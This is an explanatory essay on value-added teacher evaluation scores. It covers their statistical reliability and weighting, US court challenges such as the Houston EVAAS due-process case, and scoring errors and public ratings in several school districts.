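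The component for pupils' results uses simpler measures than value-added, such as the percentage of pupils whose second-semester growth was at least 1.4 times what the test company expected. Houston ranks teachers on each measure and converts the rank into points, which creates another abrupt jump. On the growth measure, a teacher at the 39th percentile earns 11 points out of 20, while one at the 40th earns 13, the same as a teacher at the 91st.

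Since the 2026–27 school year, a returning teacher's level has also decided their salary, which ranges from $70,000 to $101,000, according to Houston Independent School District's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained*. The district says the distribution of levels prevents rating inflation. The district bases salaries in the first year on a single year's rating and salaries in later years on a two-year average, and it limits how far a rating can move in one year. The Defender Network reports that parents and teachers objected to the ranking as "stack ranking", or grading staff on a curve regardless of their absolute performance.

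### What the weights did

Districts combined value-added ratings with other evidence, so the score's official weight was open to negotiation. In Houston, pupils' performance counted for 50 per cent of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2014–15 the district cut this to 30 per cent, with 50 per cent for classroom practice and 20 per cent for professional expectations. A teacher who scored 1 out of 5 for pupils' performance and 4 out of 5 for everything else would get 2.5 overall under the old weights and 3.1 under the new ones.

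A component's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its official weight, so the weight alone can be a poor guide. In a system where observations are worth 60 points and tests 40, observation scores might have a standard deviation of 2 points and test scores one of 6. If the two are unrelated, tests account for 36 ÷ (36 + 4), or 90 per cent, of the variance in teachers' totals.

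New York came close to this situation in 2012–13. The part of the evaluation based mainly on observations counted for 60 per cent, and 98 per cent of teachers got one of the top two ratings on it, according to Chalkbeat's *Few principals statewide gave teachers low marks in first round* (2014). About 4 per cent got low ratings on the other 40 per cent, which came from state and local tests. That was nearly nine times the share who got the lowest rating on observations. NCTQ's *Evaluation of Effectiveness* explains that a teacher rated "ineffective" on both pupil-achievement parts was rated "ineffective" overall, regardless of their observation score.

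Houston's school board had a goal of removing ineffective teachers, and it used only the value-added result to decide who counted as ineffective. Reducing that result's weight in the appraisal from 50 to 30 per cent therefore did not affect these decisions.

### Teachers without a score of their own

Teachers of untested subjects such as art, music and physical education get no value-added score of their own, so some states and districts used a school-wide score instead. Teachers in Tennessee and Florida sued because their evaluations used results from pupils or subjects they did not teach. By November 2014, 465 of New York's 726 evaluation plans, or 64 per cent, included school-wide measures, according to the New York State Education Department.

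School-wide scores are more reliable than individual teachers' scores because they include many more pupils. In New York's 2016/17 data, growth scores had a reliability of 0.92 for schools and between 0.74 and 0.90 for teachers, depending on the grade and subject. The only noise included in these figures is sampling error. But a precise estimate of a school's results is of little use for judging its music teacher. If that teacher doubled how much pupils learned about music, the school's mathematics and reading scores might not change. Every teacher in the school would also get the same score, so a principal could not use it to choose among them.

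Supporters of shared scores usually argue that they encourage cooperation. Houston Independent School District now gives everyone in a school, including the principal, the same score for meeting the school's action plan, reasoning that all staff contribute to its success. The score is 5 per cent of the evaluation, so it can do little harm to any one person.

Teachers could also benefit from teaching an untested subject. New York let districts devise their own growth measures for these teachers, and 64 per cent of those measured this way were rated "highly effective", compared with 7 per cent of teachers with state growth percentiles, according to an article in The Hechinger Report whose author was a consultant on two lawsuits over the ratings. Two equally good teachers could therefore have very different chances of a top rating because one taught mathematics and the other art.

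### Several measures and the problem of alignment

Supporters of value-added scores usually answered worries about noise by saying that no teacher should be judged on test scores alone. The statistical case for this is good. Suppose value-added scores and observation ratings each have a reliability of 0.48, reflect the same lasting quality and have unrelated errors. The formula for averaging two years of scores also applies to averaging two measures:

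**0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 2) = 0.65**

A class that had flu on test day may still have had excellent lessons in October, and a principal who saw those lessons can correct the error in the score.

That correction disappears if the principal copies the score as the observation rating, because the district then counts one measure twice and the reliability stays at 0.48. If the principal moves the rating halfway towards the score, the reliability of the average is 0.60 and the correlation between the two measures rises from 0.48 to 0.86. The evidence then looks more consistent even though it is less informative.

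Houston teachers alleged that the district required supervisors to bring their ratings of classroom practice into line with EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found enough evidence on both sides for a factual dispute, but never resolved it because the teachers' legal claim on this point failed for other reasons. Even without a policy, supervisors had a reason to align their ratings, since Houston also evaluated principals on whether the district met its goal of removing low-scoring teachers.

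A district could have a good reason to question observation ratings that differ from value-added scores. When 98 per cent of teachers do well on observations, some principals are probably being too generous, and a low score may justify another classroom visit. But the visit adds information only if the principal is free to conclude that the score is wrong.

Principals' ratings can also become less reliable without any pressure to match a score. Grissom and Loeb (2017) suggest that principals may rate teachers more candidly when little depends on the rating, while politics and a reluctance to have difficult conversations can distort ratings that carry consequences. Making a teacher's job depend on the combined rating may therefore make the principal's rating a weaker check on the score's mistakes.

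## What courts decided when teachers challenged their scores

Teachers who lost a bonus or a contract because of a low score could challenge the decision in court. By February 2016, teachers and their unions had brought 15 important lawsuits over value-added scores in seven states, according to Big Education Ape's *Tennessee's Trout/Taylor Value-Added Lawsuit Dismissed* (2016).

The federal suits relied mainly on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Judges have drawn two rights from those words, and they treated teachers' claims under each very differently. Procedural due process requires notice and a meaningful hearing before government takes away a protected interest, such as a tenured public job, so teachers could argue that they had no fair chance to contest a score. Substantive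 due process requires the policy itself to have some rational connection to a legitimate aim, so they could also argue that a score was a bad measure.

### The secret calculation in Houston

The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with more than 6,100 members, sued the Houston school district in 2014 together with nine teachers. They wanted an order to stop the district from using EVAAS scores to end contracts, and did not ask for damages. The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can give only if no important fact is in dispute. At that stage the judge must read the evidence in favour of the other side, here the teachers. In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, decided three claims for the district and refused to decide the fourth in its favour:

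| Claim | What the teachers argued | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | They could not get the information they needed to contest a dismissal based on EVAAS | Claim survived |
| Substantive due process (rationality) | The scores had no rational connection to the aim of employing effective teachers | District won |
| Substantive due process (vagueness) | The system did not tell teachers how to earn a better rating | District won |
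| Equal protection | Supervisors had to match their classroom ratings to the scores | District won |

To bring the procedural claim, the teachers first had to show that the scores threatened something the Constitution protects, such as a property right in their jobs. A Texas teacher has that right under a continuing contract, which a district can end only for good cause. A teacher on a fixed-term contract has it until the term ends. Houston no longer offered continuing contracts, but hundreds of its teachers still had them.

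The district replied that it had never dismissed anyone solely for a low score. Smith thought the record showed otherwise. The school board's goal amounted to removing 85 per cent of the teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective. The union's president, Zeph Capo, named 12 members with continuing contracts whom the district had pushed out over low scores between 2012 and 2014. The district confirmed that four of them had received letters saying the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them, based on weak pupil progress or value-added scores. The district had also approved severance packages for dozens of other teachers.

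All 12 teachers had resigned, retired or moved to another post before any dismissal hearing. Smith did not think this defeated their case, because an employee who must choose between resigning and being fired can still claim a due process violation. The teachers were also asking for an order to prevent future harm, so a realistic threat of that harm was enough.

Dismissed teachers could not check their scores. SAS calculated every score, treated its software as a trade secret, and would not reveal it to the district or to teachers. When the union asked for the information, in the lawsuit and under public-records law, the district refused, saying it did not have it. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so, and that teachers could not recalculate their own scores. Rothstein, the teachers' expert witness, saw far more of the computer code than any teacher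 could and still could not reproduce the scores.

Smith defined error narrowly for this claim. A score was accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, using the right test results and working software. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question, and even a teacher who accepted value-added models could want to know whether someone had entered the wrong marks.

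Small mistakes of this kind can change a rating. Suppose a teacher with 25 pupils has a score of −0.19 and a standard error of 0.10, a ratio of −1.9, which Houston called "below". If a clerk wrongly adds a child from another class who scored 1.0 standard deviations below the prediction, the teacher's score falls to −0.22 and the ratio to about −2.3, which is "well below". The teacher might notice, because Houston gave teachers a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching they were responsible for. But the teacher could not use the list to find a wrong test result from two years earlier or a fault in the code.

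Even a teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district said in its FAQ that SAS could redo the analysis only for the whole district, which meant Houston would have to pay again and every other teacher's report might change. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on all the others, a teacher needs the data behind all of them to verify one.

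Correcting one pupil's record can change other teachers' scores, but usually very little. The change matters most for teachers close to a boundary between ratings. Houston's scores had two decimal places, and Judge Smith pointed out that an error of 0.01 could change a rating. The cost of recalculating the scores was a more general obstacle, since the district had to pay for a correction and only the teacher was sure to benefit.

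### The right to test the evidence

Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Williams, 1982), a drug-testing decision by the federal appeals court that covers Texas. James Banks and Harold Faulkner, air traffic controllers in Fort Worth, gave urine samples at their supervisor's request in March 1980. A private laboratory reported traces of cocaine, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dismissed both controllers that August. On appeal, their lawyer asked for the samples for retesting, but the FAA had let the laboratory throw them away.

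The FAA argued that the controllers could still cross-examine the laboratory's director and dispute its general methods. The judges found this inadequate because the director was bound to defend the laboratory's work, and only another laboratory test could effectively answer the first. The FAA also argued that it had no duty to keep samples held by a private company. Williams answered that laboratories could preserve samples for years at minimal cost, and that an agency planning to rely on the samples had to make sure they were kept. The court excluded the results and, because no other credible evidence of drug use remained, reversed the dismissals. It still allowed the FAA to test the two controllers for a reasonable period because of the danger to air traffic.

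The decision does not give employees a right to retest everything. Williams contrasted the controllers' case, which rested entirely on the samples, with an earlier case in which government chemists had destroyed a drug they had made from seized chemicals. The defendant's conviction in that case stood because the charge was conspiracy to make the drug, and the missing sample would not have changed the verdict.

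Smith thought Houston's teachers were in the same position as Banks and Faulkner. The district had given them an overview of value-added measurement, a description of the method and instructions for reading their reports, much as the FAA had described the laboratory's methods, but none of this let a teacher check a particular score. He considered the teachers' argument stronger in one respect. A urine test looks for a physical substance by a widely accepted procedure, and most states set standards for the testing laboratories. An EVAAS score estimates something intangible by a method that, as the district admitted, academics vigorously debated, and no comparable standards existed for it.

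The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to "put SAS out of business" by forcing it to publish its secrets. Smith agreed, but added that those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He concluded that when a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. This remedy protected the teachers' property interest in their jobs without taking away SAS's property interest in its code.

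The district also argued that a hearing officer could give the score whatever weight seemed right, whereas the drug tests had decided the controllers' cases. *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case mentioned in Smith's opinion, gives this argument some support. In that case, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a secret risk-assessment program in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. But Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that a Houston hearing officer could freely disregard the score, given the board's goal and its rule that low scores were a ground for non-renewal.

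That conclusion was an inference from the district's policies. None of the 12 teachers had reached a hearing, so their cases could not show how officers treated the scores. At least three-quarters of the low-scoring teachers kept their jobs each year, which suggests that a low score did not decide the outcome for most of them. It could still have been decisive for the teachers the district tried to remove, and they are the ones who have the procedural right.

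### A ruling and a settlement

Smith had refused to end the procedural claim in the district's favour before trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017 and no trial took place. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the Houston union's national union, set out the terms in its *Federal Suit Settlement*. The district promised not to use a value-added score to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge it. It also agreed to set up a panel of teachers and district representatives to make recommendations on appraisal, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

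Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, describes the promise as covering "unverifiable" scores. That wording would still allow a model that teachers can check. Capo thought the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor that could or would meet the court's standard. The district had already stopped using EVAAS, but while the case was pending it admitted that it was still considering value-added models, including EVAAS.

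The promise was about dismissal, and neither account mentions a ban on using the scores for bonuses. One magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts. SAS never had to disclose its code, and no court decided whether the Houston scores were correct.

### Why a poor measure could be lawful

Smith rejected the teachers' claim that EVAAS was irrational, even though he accepted their criticisms of it for the sake of argument. The teachers said the scores were volatile, biased by the type and size of class, sensitive to the choice of model and test, and often inconsistent with other evidence about a teacher. Smith ruled that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". The teachers' own expert, Rothstein, weakened their claim by agreeing under questioning that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between a teacher's EVAAS score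 and the teacher's effect on test results.

The vagueness claim failed because teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how the system worked. A rule can be unfair or prone to error without being too vague to follow. The equal protection claim failed because Smith did not see how aligning supervisors' ratings with the scores sorted teachers into different classes.

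On rationality, Smith was following three earlier rulings. In one of them, *Wagner v. Haslam*, Judge Aleta Trauger of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee explained the test for the teachers and other non-lawyers she expected to read the decision. According to her decision, a policy is "rational" if it has some conceivable connection with a legitimate aim. It need not be sensible, effective or supported by evidence, and officials do not have to show that they had that connection in mind. Her examples of an irrational measure were rating Tennessee teachers by the test scores of pupils in Arizona, or by whether a Nashville baseball team had a winning season.

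Theresa Wagner, one of the plaintiffs, taught physical education in Nashville. She had no value-added score of her own, so the district used her school's. In 2011–12 and 2012–13, the school's score and her overall rating were both 5 out of 5. In 2013–14 the school's score dropped to 1. Her lesson observations stayed high, but the school's score counted for 40 per cent of her evaluation, so her overall rating fell to 3 and she lost the chance of a bonus. Jennifer Braeuner, an art teacher in another district, also fell from 5 to 3 because of her school's score, and became ineligible for tenure for the time being.

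Trauger found it rational to use school-wide scores. She reasoned that good physical education might make pupils healthier and more attentive in other lessons, and that a shared score might encourage every teacher to help the whole school. Businesses also reward staff for a company's overall results. She conceded that the link between one teacher's work and the school's scores was "attenuated, at best". Some Tennessee districts used school-wide scores even for subjects where the state had approved a better measure. Trauger thought this seemed very unfair but not irrational.

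The plaintiffs did not challenge individual TVAAS scores, so *Wagner* did not decide whether they were fair. Trauger suggested that the teachers might have had a better argument under Tennessee's rules. State law called for a strong relationship between the assessment and the curriculum, and the state's policy said that districts "will" choose from the approved alternatives, which some had apparently not done. As a federal judge, she did not have to decide whether officials had followed these rules.

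*Cook v. Bennett* (Pryor, 2015), decided by a federal appeals court a few weeks after *Wagner*, had reached a similar result. A 2011 Florida law based at least half of every teacher's evaluation on pupils' growth, but the state's model worked as designed only for English in grades 4 to 10 and mathematics in grades 4 to 8. Districts scored music teachers in those grades on their pupils' English and mathematics results. They scored teachers of younger or older pupils on the whole school's results, which came from children those teachers did not teach. Seven teachers and three local unions sued three school districts and state officials.

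The teachers pointed to two older cases in which courts had struck down tests. Florida had required pupils to pass an exam to graduate without showing that schools had taught the material, and a Mississippi school district had required its teachers to reach a minimum score on the Graduate Record Examination, a postgraduate admission test. Pryor said those cases were different because neither test could serve its purpose at all. The Florida teachers had conceded that a policymaker could reasonably believe the model captured some small effect of a teacher on pupils or on the school. That was enough, although the model "may even be a poor one" for improving teaching.

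Walker, the trial judge, doubted that anyone would call the system fair to teachers outside the tested subjects, according to the National Education Policy Center. Walker still ruled against them because the legal question was whether anyone could conceive of a rational basis for the policy.

### Twenty-two pupils and 68 per cent confidence

*Cook* and *Wagner* concerned teachers scored on subjects they did not teach. Lisa Trout and Mark Taylor, of Knox County, Tennessee, had individual TVAAS scores, so their case raised the question of noise in the scores more directly. According to Chalkbeat's *Federal judge dismisses TEA lawsuit challenging TVAAS in teacher bonuses* (2016), both had strong classroom observations but scores too low for a bonus of up to $2,000. Taylor said that his score came from 22 of his 142 pupils. *Education Week* (2016) reported that his four other classes were advanced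 and their pupils did not take the state's end-of-course test.

A class of 22 pupils is not unusually small for a value-added score. On the earlier assumptions, it gives a standard error of 0.11, only slightly worse than for a class of 25. The larger problem is that the score covered only one of Taylor's five classes. If he taught the advanced classes well and the fifth badly, the score would reflect only the fifth, and anything that disrupted that class that year would lower the evaluation of his whole job. William Sanders, who designed TVAAS and knew Taylor's parents, answered "of course not" when asked whether so small a fraction of pupils could properly support an overall evaluation of a teacher.

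The judge, Harry Mattice, found the criticism compelling but dismissed the case. He held that the teachers had no property right in a bonus, so their due process claim failed regardless of the quality of the scores. He also wrote that the scores would pass the rationality test. The teachers had complained that TVAAS relied on a confidence level of only 68 per cent. In part of his reasoning, which Smith quotes in the Houston opinion, Mattice replied that a party wins a civil trial by showing that its case is more likely true than not, which he put at 51 per cent. He reasoned that if 51 per cent is enough to decide a lawsuit, 68 per cent must be enough for a rational policy.

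The argument compares two different quantities. If errors follow a bell curve, a range of one standard error on either side of the estimate will contain the true value 68 per cent of the time over many teachers. The 51 per cent standard is about how likely a particular claim is, given the evidence.

The second kind of probability can be calculated for the example class of 25 pupils, where teachers' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.15 and the standard error was 0.10. For a teacher who scores one standard error below average, at −0.10, the estimated true effect shrinks to −0.07, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.083. The chance that the teacher is truly below average is about 80 per cent, compared with the 51 per cent that the judge had in mind. So the flaw in the comparison did not necessarily hurt the teachers.

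But "more likely than not below average" is a very weak finding. On the same assumptions, a teacher with a score of only −0.01 has a 53 per cent chance of being below average and would also meet the standard. If there is no bias, so would nearly every teacher with a negative score, about half the profession. Decisions about money or jobs need to take account of how far below average a teacher probably is and how much harm a mistake would do, and the 51 per cent standard covers neither.

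Smith gave Mattice's reasoning on rationality limited weight, treating the case as persuasive only. The Houston teachers argued that Mattice's remarks on rationality were unnecessary to his decision, since the lack of a property right had already settled it. Mattice had also noted that nobody disputed that researchers had validated TVAAS, whereas the Houston teachers did dispute it. Smith still ruled for the district on rationality, because the test was so lenient that the dispute made no difference.

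### Sheri Lederman's single point

Sheri Lederman had taught in the Great Neck district, on Long Island, since 1997. Her growth score fell from 14 out of 20 ("effective") in 2012–13 to 1 ("ineffective") in 2013–14. She learned from the state's education department that she could not appeal the score. She then sued under a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of state agencies, and in May 2016 a state trial judge threw out the score.

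Lederman's case used a different legal test. The judge, McDonough, had to decide whether her score was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that officials had given it without a sound basis in reason or regard for the facts. Lederman bore the burden of proof, which McDonough described as high. But the test required the judge to examine the evidence about one score, whereas the federal courts had asked only whether anyone could imagine a reason for the policy. Lederman also did not have to prove a property right. The state objected that she had lost no job or pay and that the public could not see her score, but McDonough let the case continue.

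In 2013–14, 61 per cent of Lederman's pupils met the state's standard in English and 72 per cent in mathematics, compared with 31 per cent across the state. The year before, 69 per cent had met it in each subject. Her principal and superintendent called the results "extraordinarily effective teaching".

The state answered that she was confusing achievement with growth. Daniel Sherman, an economist at the company that built the model, reported that 26 of 32 results in her class were worse than those of similar pupils. (The opinion describes these as 32 students, but the percentages fit a class of about 18, so the 32 results probably cover two subjects.) This was good evidence that something had gone wrong that year. If each result were independent and equally likely to be better or worse than those of similar pupils, 26 or more of the 32 would be worse about three times in 10,000. A pupil's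 two results are not independent, though, and if they were always both better or both worse, the chance would rise to about 1 in 100. But among thousands of teachers, a 1-in-100 event happens to many each year.

Besides chance in individual pupils' results, a shock that affected the whole class or a test that left very strong pupils little room to improve would produce the same pattern without any change in the teaching. Lederman described a child who scored 394 in third-grade mathematics, better than almost everyone in the state. The model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The child answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, which gave a score of 377 and a growth percentile of only 27.

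Sherman had a reply to the charge that the model punished teachers of strong classes. He selected the 100 teachers in the state whose pupils had the most similar earlier scores to Lederman's. Of these, 5 were "highly effective", 80 "effective", 12 "developing" and 3 "ineffective". The bottom two ratings therefore covered 15 per cent of the comparison group and, on Pallas's figures, 16 per cent of teachers across the state. On those numbers, teachers of such pupils were not at an obvious disadvantage. The judge thought the comparison lacked enough detail to analyse, and ruled on five grounds:

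- The evidence that such models were biased against teachers of very strong and very weak pupils was convincing.
- Lederman's class was small and had a large share of strong pupils, which had a disproportionate effect on the score.
- Strong pupils could not show growth in the way that weaker pupils could.
- The state had not explained the fall from 14 to 1, although her pupils' results were similar in both years.
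- The state placed teachers on a "bell curve" with predetermined shares in each rating, whether pupils' results rose or fell.

The judge called the last ground, the curve, the most telling. The state's lawyers had said little to defend the curve or to answer the concern about possible bias against teachers of strong pupils, so the ruling reflects a weak defence as well as a weak score. As the previous section explained, the share of New York teachers in each rating came from cut-offs measured from the average, not from strict quotas. This might have helped the state if its lawyers had explained it.

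The fourth ground is less conclusive than it looks, because similar results in two years do not imply similar growth. The second class may have started from a higher level. If one class is expected to average 70 and averages 72, and the next is expected to average 75 and also averages 72, the teacher's score should fall. The judge recognised the difference between achievement and growth but thought the state had not used it to explain so large a drop. Lederman's results the next year supported her case. Her 2014–15 score was much closer to 14 than to 1, and her rating went back to "effective". A teacher can have a bad year, but a one-year shock would also produce a drop of two categories followed by an equal rise.

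Lederman had wanted the judge to ban the model. Before the ruling, New York suspended the use of the scores in decisions about teachers' jobs and created an appeal procedure, so the judge considered that part of the case moot and declined to rule on it. The order cancelled Lederman's score and rating from one year. It changed nothing for the other teachers whom the same model had rated "ineffective", although any of them could now cite its reasoning.

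### New Mexico and the state courts

In December 2015 David Thomson, a state judge in Santa Fe, went further than the New York court and suspended penalties under a whole evaluation system. He issued a preliminary injunction that barred New Mexico from using its ratings to penalise teachers until their lawsuit went to trial. A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that courts can grant when waiting for a trial could do lasting harm, and it does not finally decide who is right. Lederman's lawyer sent the New York court a copy of the order within days.

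In January 2019 Michelle Lujan Grisham, the newly elected governor, ordered New Mexico to stop using pupils' test scores to evaluate teachers, which settled the matter.

Texas teachers also won a change in state rules by negotiation. Four teachers' organisations had challenged the state's new appraisal system, which required districts to measure pupils' growth in one of four ways, including value-added scores. ATPE (2017), one of the four organisations, reported that the state agreed in May 2017, the month of the Houston ruling, to delete the list of measures. But districts still had to measure growth for each teacher and were free to use value-added scores to do it, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas*.

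### Accuracy and the chance to check

In the three cases that districts and states won outright, the judges criticised the scores or the way officials used them. They let the policies stand because a poor measure can still have some connection with good teaching, and because they thought elected officials should correct bad policies. Trauger had some evidence that elected officials would do so. Between 2011 and 2015 Tennessee's legislature cut the weight of growth scores for teachers without individual scores from 35 per cent to 25, and then to 10 for the following year.

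The Houston claim survived because the judge had to decide whether teachers had a fair chance to answer the evidence against them, not whether value-added scores were any good. Judges are used to deciding that kind of question, and they do not need to understand a statistical model to see that nobody outside SAS could check its output. The New York judge recognized how hard it is for a court to evaluate a model, and wrote that the court lacked the educational background, resources and time to propose a replacement for the state's.

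The procedural argument helps only people with a protected interest, which Houston's contracts provided and Knox County's bonuses did not. *Banks* depended on the test being the only real evidence, so a district that relied mainly on classroom observations and gave the score little weight would have a stronger defence. The only ruling on a secret value-added calculation came from one judge at a preliminary stage.

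The right to check a score does not guarantee that it will be more accurate. A district could run a crude model on its own computers, give a teacher's expert the code and the pupils' records under a confidentiality agreement, and correct any mistakes the expert found. That would probably satisfy the Houston ruling, even if the scores were noisier and more biased than those from EVAAS. A teacher with an unlucky class could confirm that the district had calculated the low score correctly, but would have no constitutional grounds to challenge it as inaccurate.

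## What school systems did with scores they could not explain

Few teachers took their scores to court, so school officials usually decided what to do about a doubtful score. Officials often knew little more than the teachers did. Houston used SAS's figures without auditing them. The Washington, DC, school district dismissed a teacher because of a scoring mistake, then learned of the mistake from its contractor.

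### A missing suffix in Washington

Washington introduced its evaluation system, IMPACT, in 2009. Mathematica Policy Research calculated the value-added scores, which by 2012–13 made up 35 per cent of the evaluation for teachers who had one. During an upgrade in 2013, a programmer left out one suffix among thousands of lines of code, according to a Politico report reposted by the blog The Principal (2014). The firm had spent 40 hours in meetings reviewing the new model and had paid independent programmers to read the code line by line, but nobody noticed the omission. Another routine review found it in November, after the district had sent out ratings, bonuses and layoff notices.

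The error affected 44 teachers. *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013) reported that this was 10 per cent of the teachers who had value-added scores, though the district described it as a small number in a workforce of 4,000. Half had received ratings that were too high and half ratings that were too low. The district had fired one teacher as "ineffective" who should have been rated "minimally effective", and three others had missed bonuses of $15,000 each. Mathematica said that individual scores had changed very little. The harm occurred because a very small change could move a teacher across the boundary between two ratings.

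The district offered the dismissed teacher a job with back pay and paid the three missing bonuses. It let the 22 teachers with inflated ratings keep them. Jason Kamras, the district's head of personnel, wrote to the union that these teachers "will be held harmless and will not be informed" of the error, in a letter published in HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative*. The decision spared people who had done nothing wrong, but any of them who scored lower the next year could not know that the earlier score had been too high.

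Kamras also said "We (DCPS) made no mistakes" and blamed the vendor, according to Education Next's *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed Up DC IMPACT Ratings*. He had some grounds for this, since the district acted on the scores only after Mathematica certified them. But the district had fired the teacher, and it had no way of its own to detect the error in the score.

### Errors that teachers could see

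In Chicago, teachers noticed a mistake in their evaluation scores before the district did. Their evaluations included performance tasks, assessments that committees of teachers wrote and teachers gave to their own classes. The district's code skipped some pupils when it matched class lists to results. According to The Chicago Reporter's *Mistakes made with teacher evaluation scores, CPS admits*, the district miscalculated 4,574 task scores for 2013–14, affecting about one educator in five, and later changed 166 teachers' ratings, most of them upwards. Several teachers had complained to their union in the autumn that their scores looked wrong, and the district acknowledged the error in February.

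Chicago's teachers could do this because they had given the tests themselves, and some had kept paper copies of the results. Washington's teachers had nothing similar to compare with their value-added scores. Even in Chicago, spotting an error was easier than getting an explanation. One arts teacher, whose rating fell from "proficient" to "developing" in the correction, asked the principal, emailed the district and called its help desk. She had to go through the union to reach someone who could discuss her case, and she still did not know whether the new rating was right.

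Vendors made mistakes elsewhere too. In Buffalo, New York, a company gave 45 per cent of the city's teachers incorrect ratings for 2014–15, according to Education Week's *Buffalo Teacher Evaluations Scored Incorrectly* (2015). In February 2016, New York State ordered its growth scores recalculated after a contractor made a data-processing error. Education Week's *Computer Glitch Throws Off New York Principals' Scores* (2016) reported that the error affected about half of 1 per cent of more than 40,000 educators, usually by no more than one point. The contractor paid for the recalculation, according to K-12 Dive, whereas Houston would have had to pay for one itself.

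### Los Angeles teachers rated by name

On 14 August 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* published ratings of the city's elementary teachers by name, on a searchable website. The newspaper had obtained seven years of test records from the school district. Richard Buddin, a RAND Corporation economist working independently, used them to calculate value-added scores in reading and mathematics. The newspaper then sorted the teachers into five levels, from "least effective" to "most effective". Critics called the published ratings public shaming. Arne Duncan, the US education secretary, said teachers should have nothing to hide.

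Briggs and Domingue (2011), in *Due Diligence and the Evaluation of Teachers*, repeated the calculation with the same records. Their estimates of how much teachers differed were similar to Buddin's, with standard deviations of about 0.20 in reading and 0.30 in mathematics. They then used a test that Rothstein had applied in North Carolina, which checks whether a pupil's future teacher appears to affect the pupil's past results. It did, especially in reading, which meant that schools were sorting pupils in ways that Buddin's model missed.

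They added a longer history of each pupil's scores, the make-up of the class and characteristics of the school to see how much this mattered. Only 46.4 per cent of teachers stayed at the same level in reading, and 60.8 per cent in mathematics. Larger reversals were less common. Of the teachers whom the new model placed in the bottom two levels, 12.6 per cent in reading and 2.7 per cent in mathematics had looked effective in the newspaper's ratings.

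The second model is not necessarily correct. If a school attracts unusually good teachers, adjusting for the school's characteristics can remove some of their real effect. The comparison therefore shows how much a published rating depended on the statistician's choices, but not which rating a teacher deserved.

Chance also affected the scores. Briggs and Domingue calculated a 95 per cent confidence range for each teacher and found that they could not distinguish between 43 and 52 per cent of teachers from average. The newspaper reduced the noise by leaving out teachers with fewer than 60 pupils, but it sorted the rest into five levels without accounting for the ranges. Briggs and Domingue estimated that it had probably misclassified about 22 per cent of these remaining teachers in reading and 14 per cent in mathematics.

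The *Times* reported that the researchers' study confirmed the newspaper's broad conclusions. The researchers objected, in a response published by the National Education Policy Center, that they had confirmed only that value-added scores vary widely from teacher to teacher.

Publication may still have had some benefit. *What Happened After the Los Angeles Times Published the Test-Based Ratings* (Ravitch, 2018) quotes a news report on research by the economist Nolan Pope, who found that teachers' value-added scores rose after publication, especially among those with the lowest ratings. Very low scores tend to rise anyway, because they are usually due partly to bad luck, so the finding depends on how well Pope separated real improvement from this effect.

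### New York City's margins of error

In the same month as the Los Angeles ratings, New York City's education department contacted reporters and encouraged them to request its own teachers' scores by name, according to WNYC's *City Teacher Data Reports Are Released* (2012). The teachers' union sued to stop the release and lost. The scores were already two years old when the city published them for about 18,000 teachers in February 2012, and the department had stopped producing them. Its chief academic officer, Shael Polakow-Suransky, told reporters that nobody should draw a conclusion from the score alone.

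Scores were percentiles from 0 to 100, and the city published margins of error that averaged 35 points in mathematics and 53 in English. Reporters disagreed about what these margins meant. WNYC wrote that a mathematics score could be 35 points off, which would put a teacher with a score of 50 anywhere from 15 to 85. DNAinfo's *City Releases Controversial Teacher Evaluation Data* (2012) gave the range as 32 to 68, treating 35 as roughly the full width.

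Even on the narrower reading, an English teacher with a score of 50 could have been anywhere from about 24 to 76. That range covered the entire "average" category, which the city gave to the middle half of its teachers. For teachers with few pupils, the margin could reach 75 points in mathematics and 87 in English, which made the score nearly useless. Averaging over several years helped, but Sean Corcoran, an economist at New York University, still found margins of 34 points in mathematics and 44 in English with four years of data, according to DNAinfo's *Controversial Teacher Evaluation Data Riddled With Problems, Experts Warn* (2012).

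The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* printed the margins of error beside the scores, as the Shanker Institute's *Reign Of Error* noted with approval. The news site GothamSchools refused to publish teachers' names because it doubted the data, according to Chalkbeat's *City releases Teacher Data Reports and a slew of caveats*.

A score's margin of error accounts for chance, but not for a wrong class list. The city had a website where teachers could check which pupils counted towards their scores. About 37 per cent used it, and 3 per cent of those found that their reports covered classes they had never taught. One teacher had a score for a semester when she was on maternity leave. Officials admitted that the published data could still contain mistakes. Douglas Harris, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, where researchers had built the city's model, called the release "at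 best unwise, at worst, absurd".

### New York State suspends the consequences

In December 2015 New York's Board of Regents, which governs education in the state, voted 15 to 1 to suspend for four years the use of its test-based growth scores in decisions about teachers' jobs, according to Newsday's *Full Regents Board to Vote on 4-Year Test Score Moratorium*. A task force appointed by the governor had recommended the suspension while the state revised its learning standards, its tests and the growth model. The official reason was therefore the change of tests and standards, and the state did not concede that earlier scores had been wrong.

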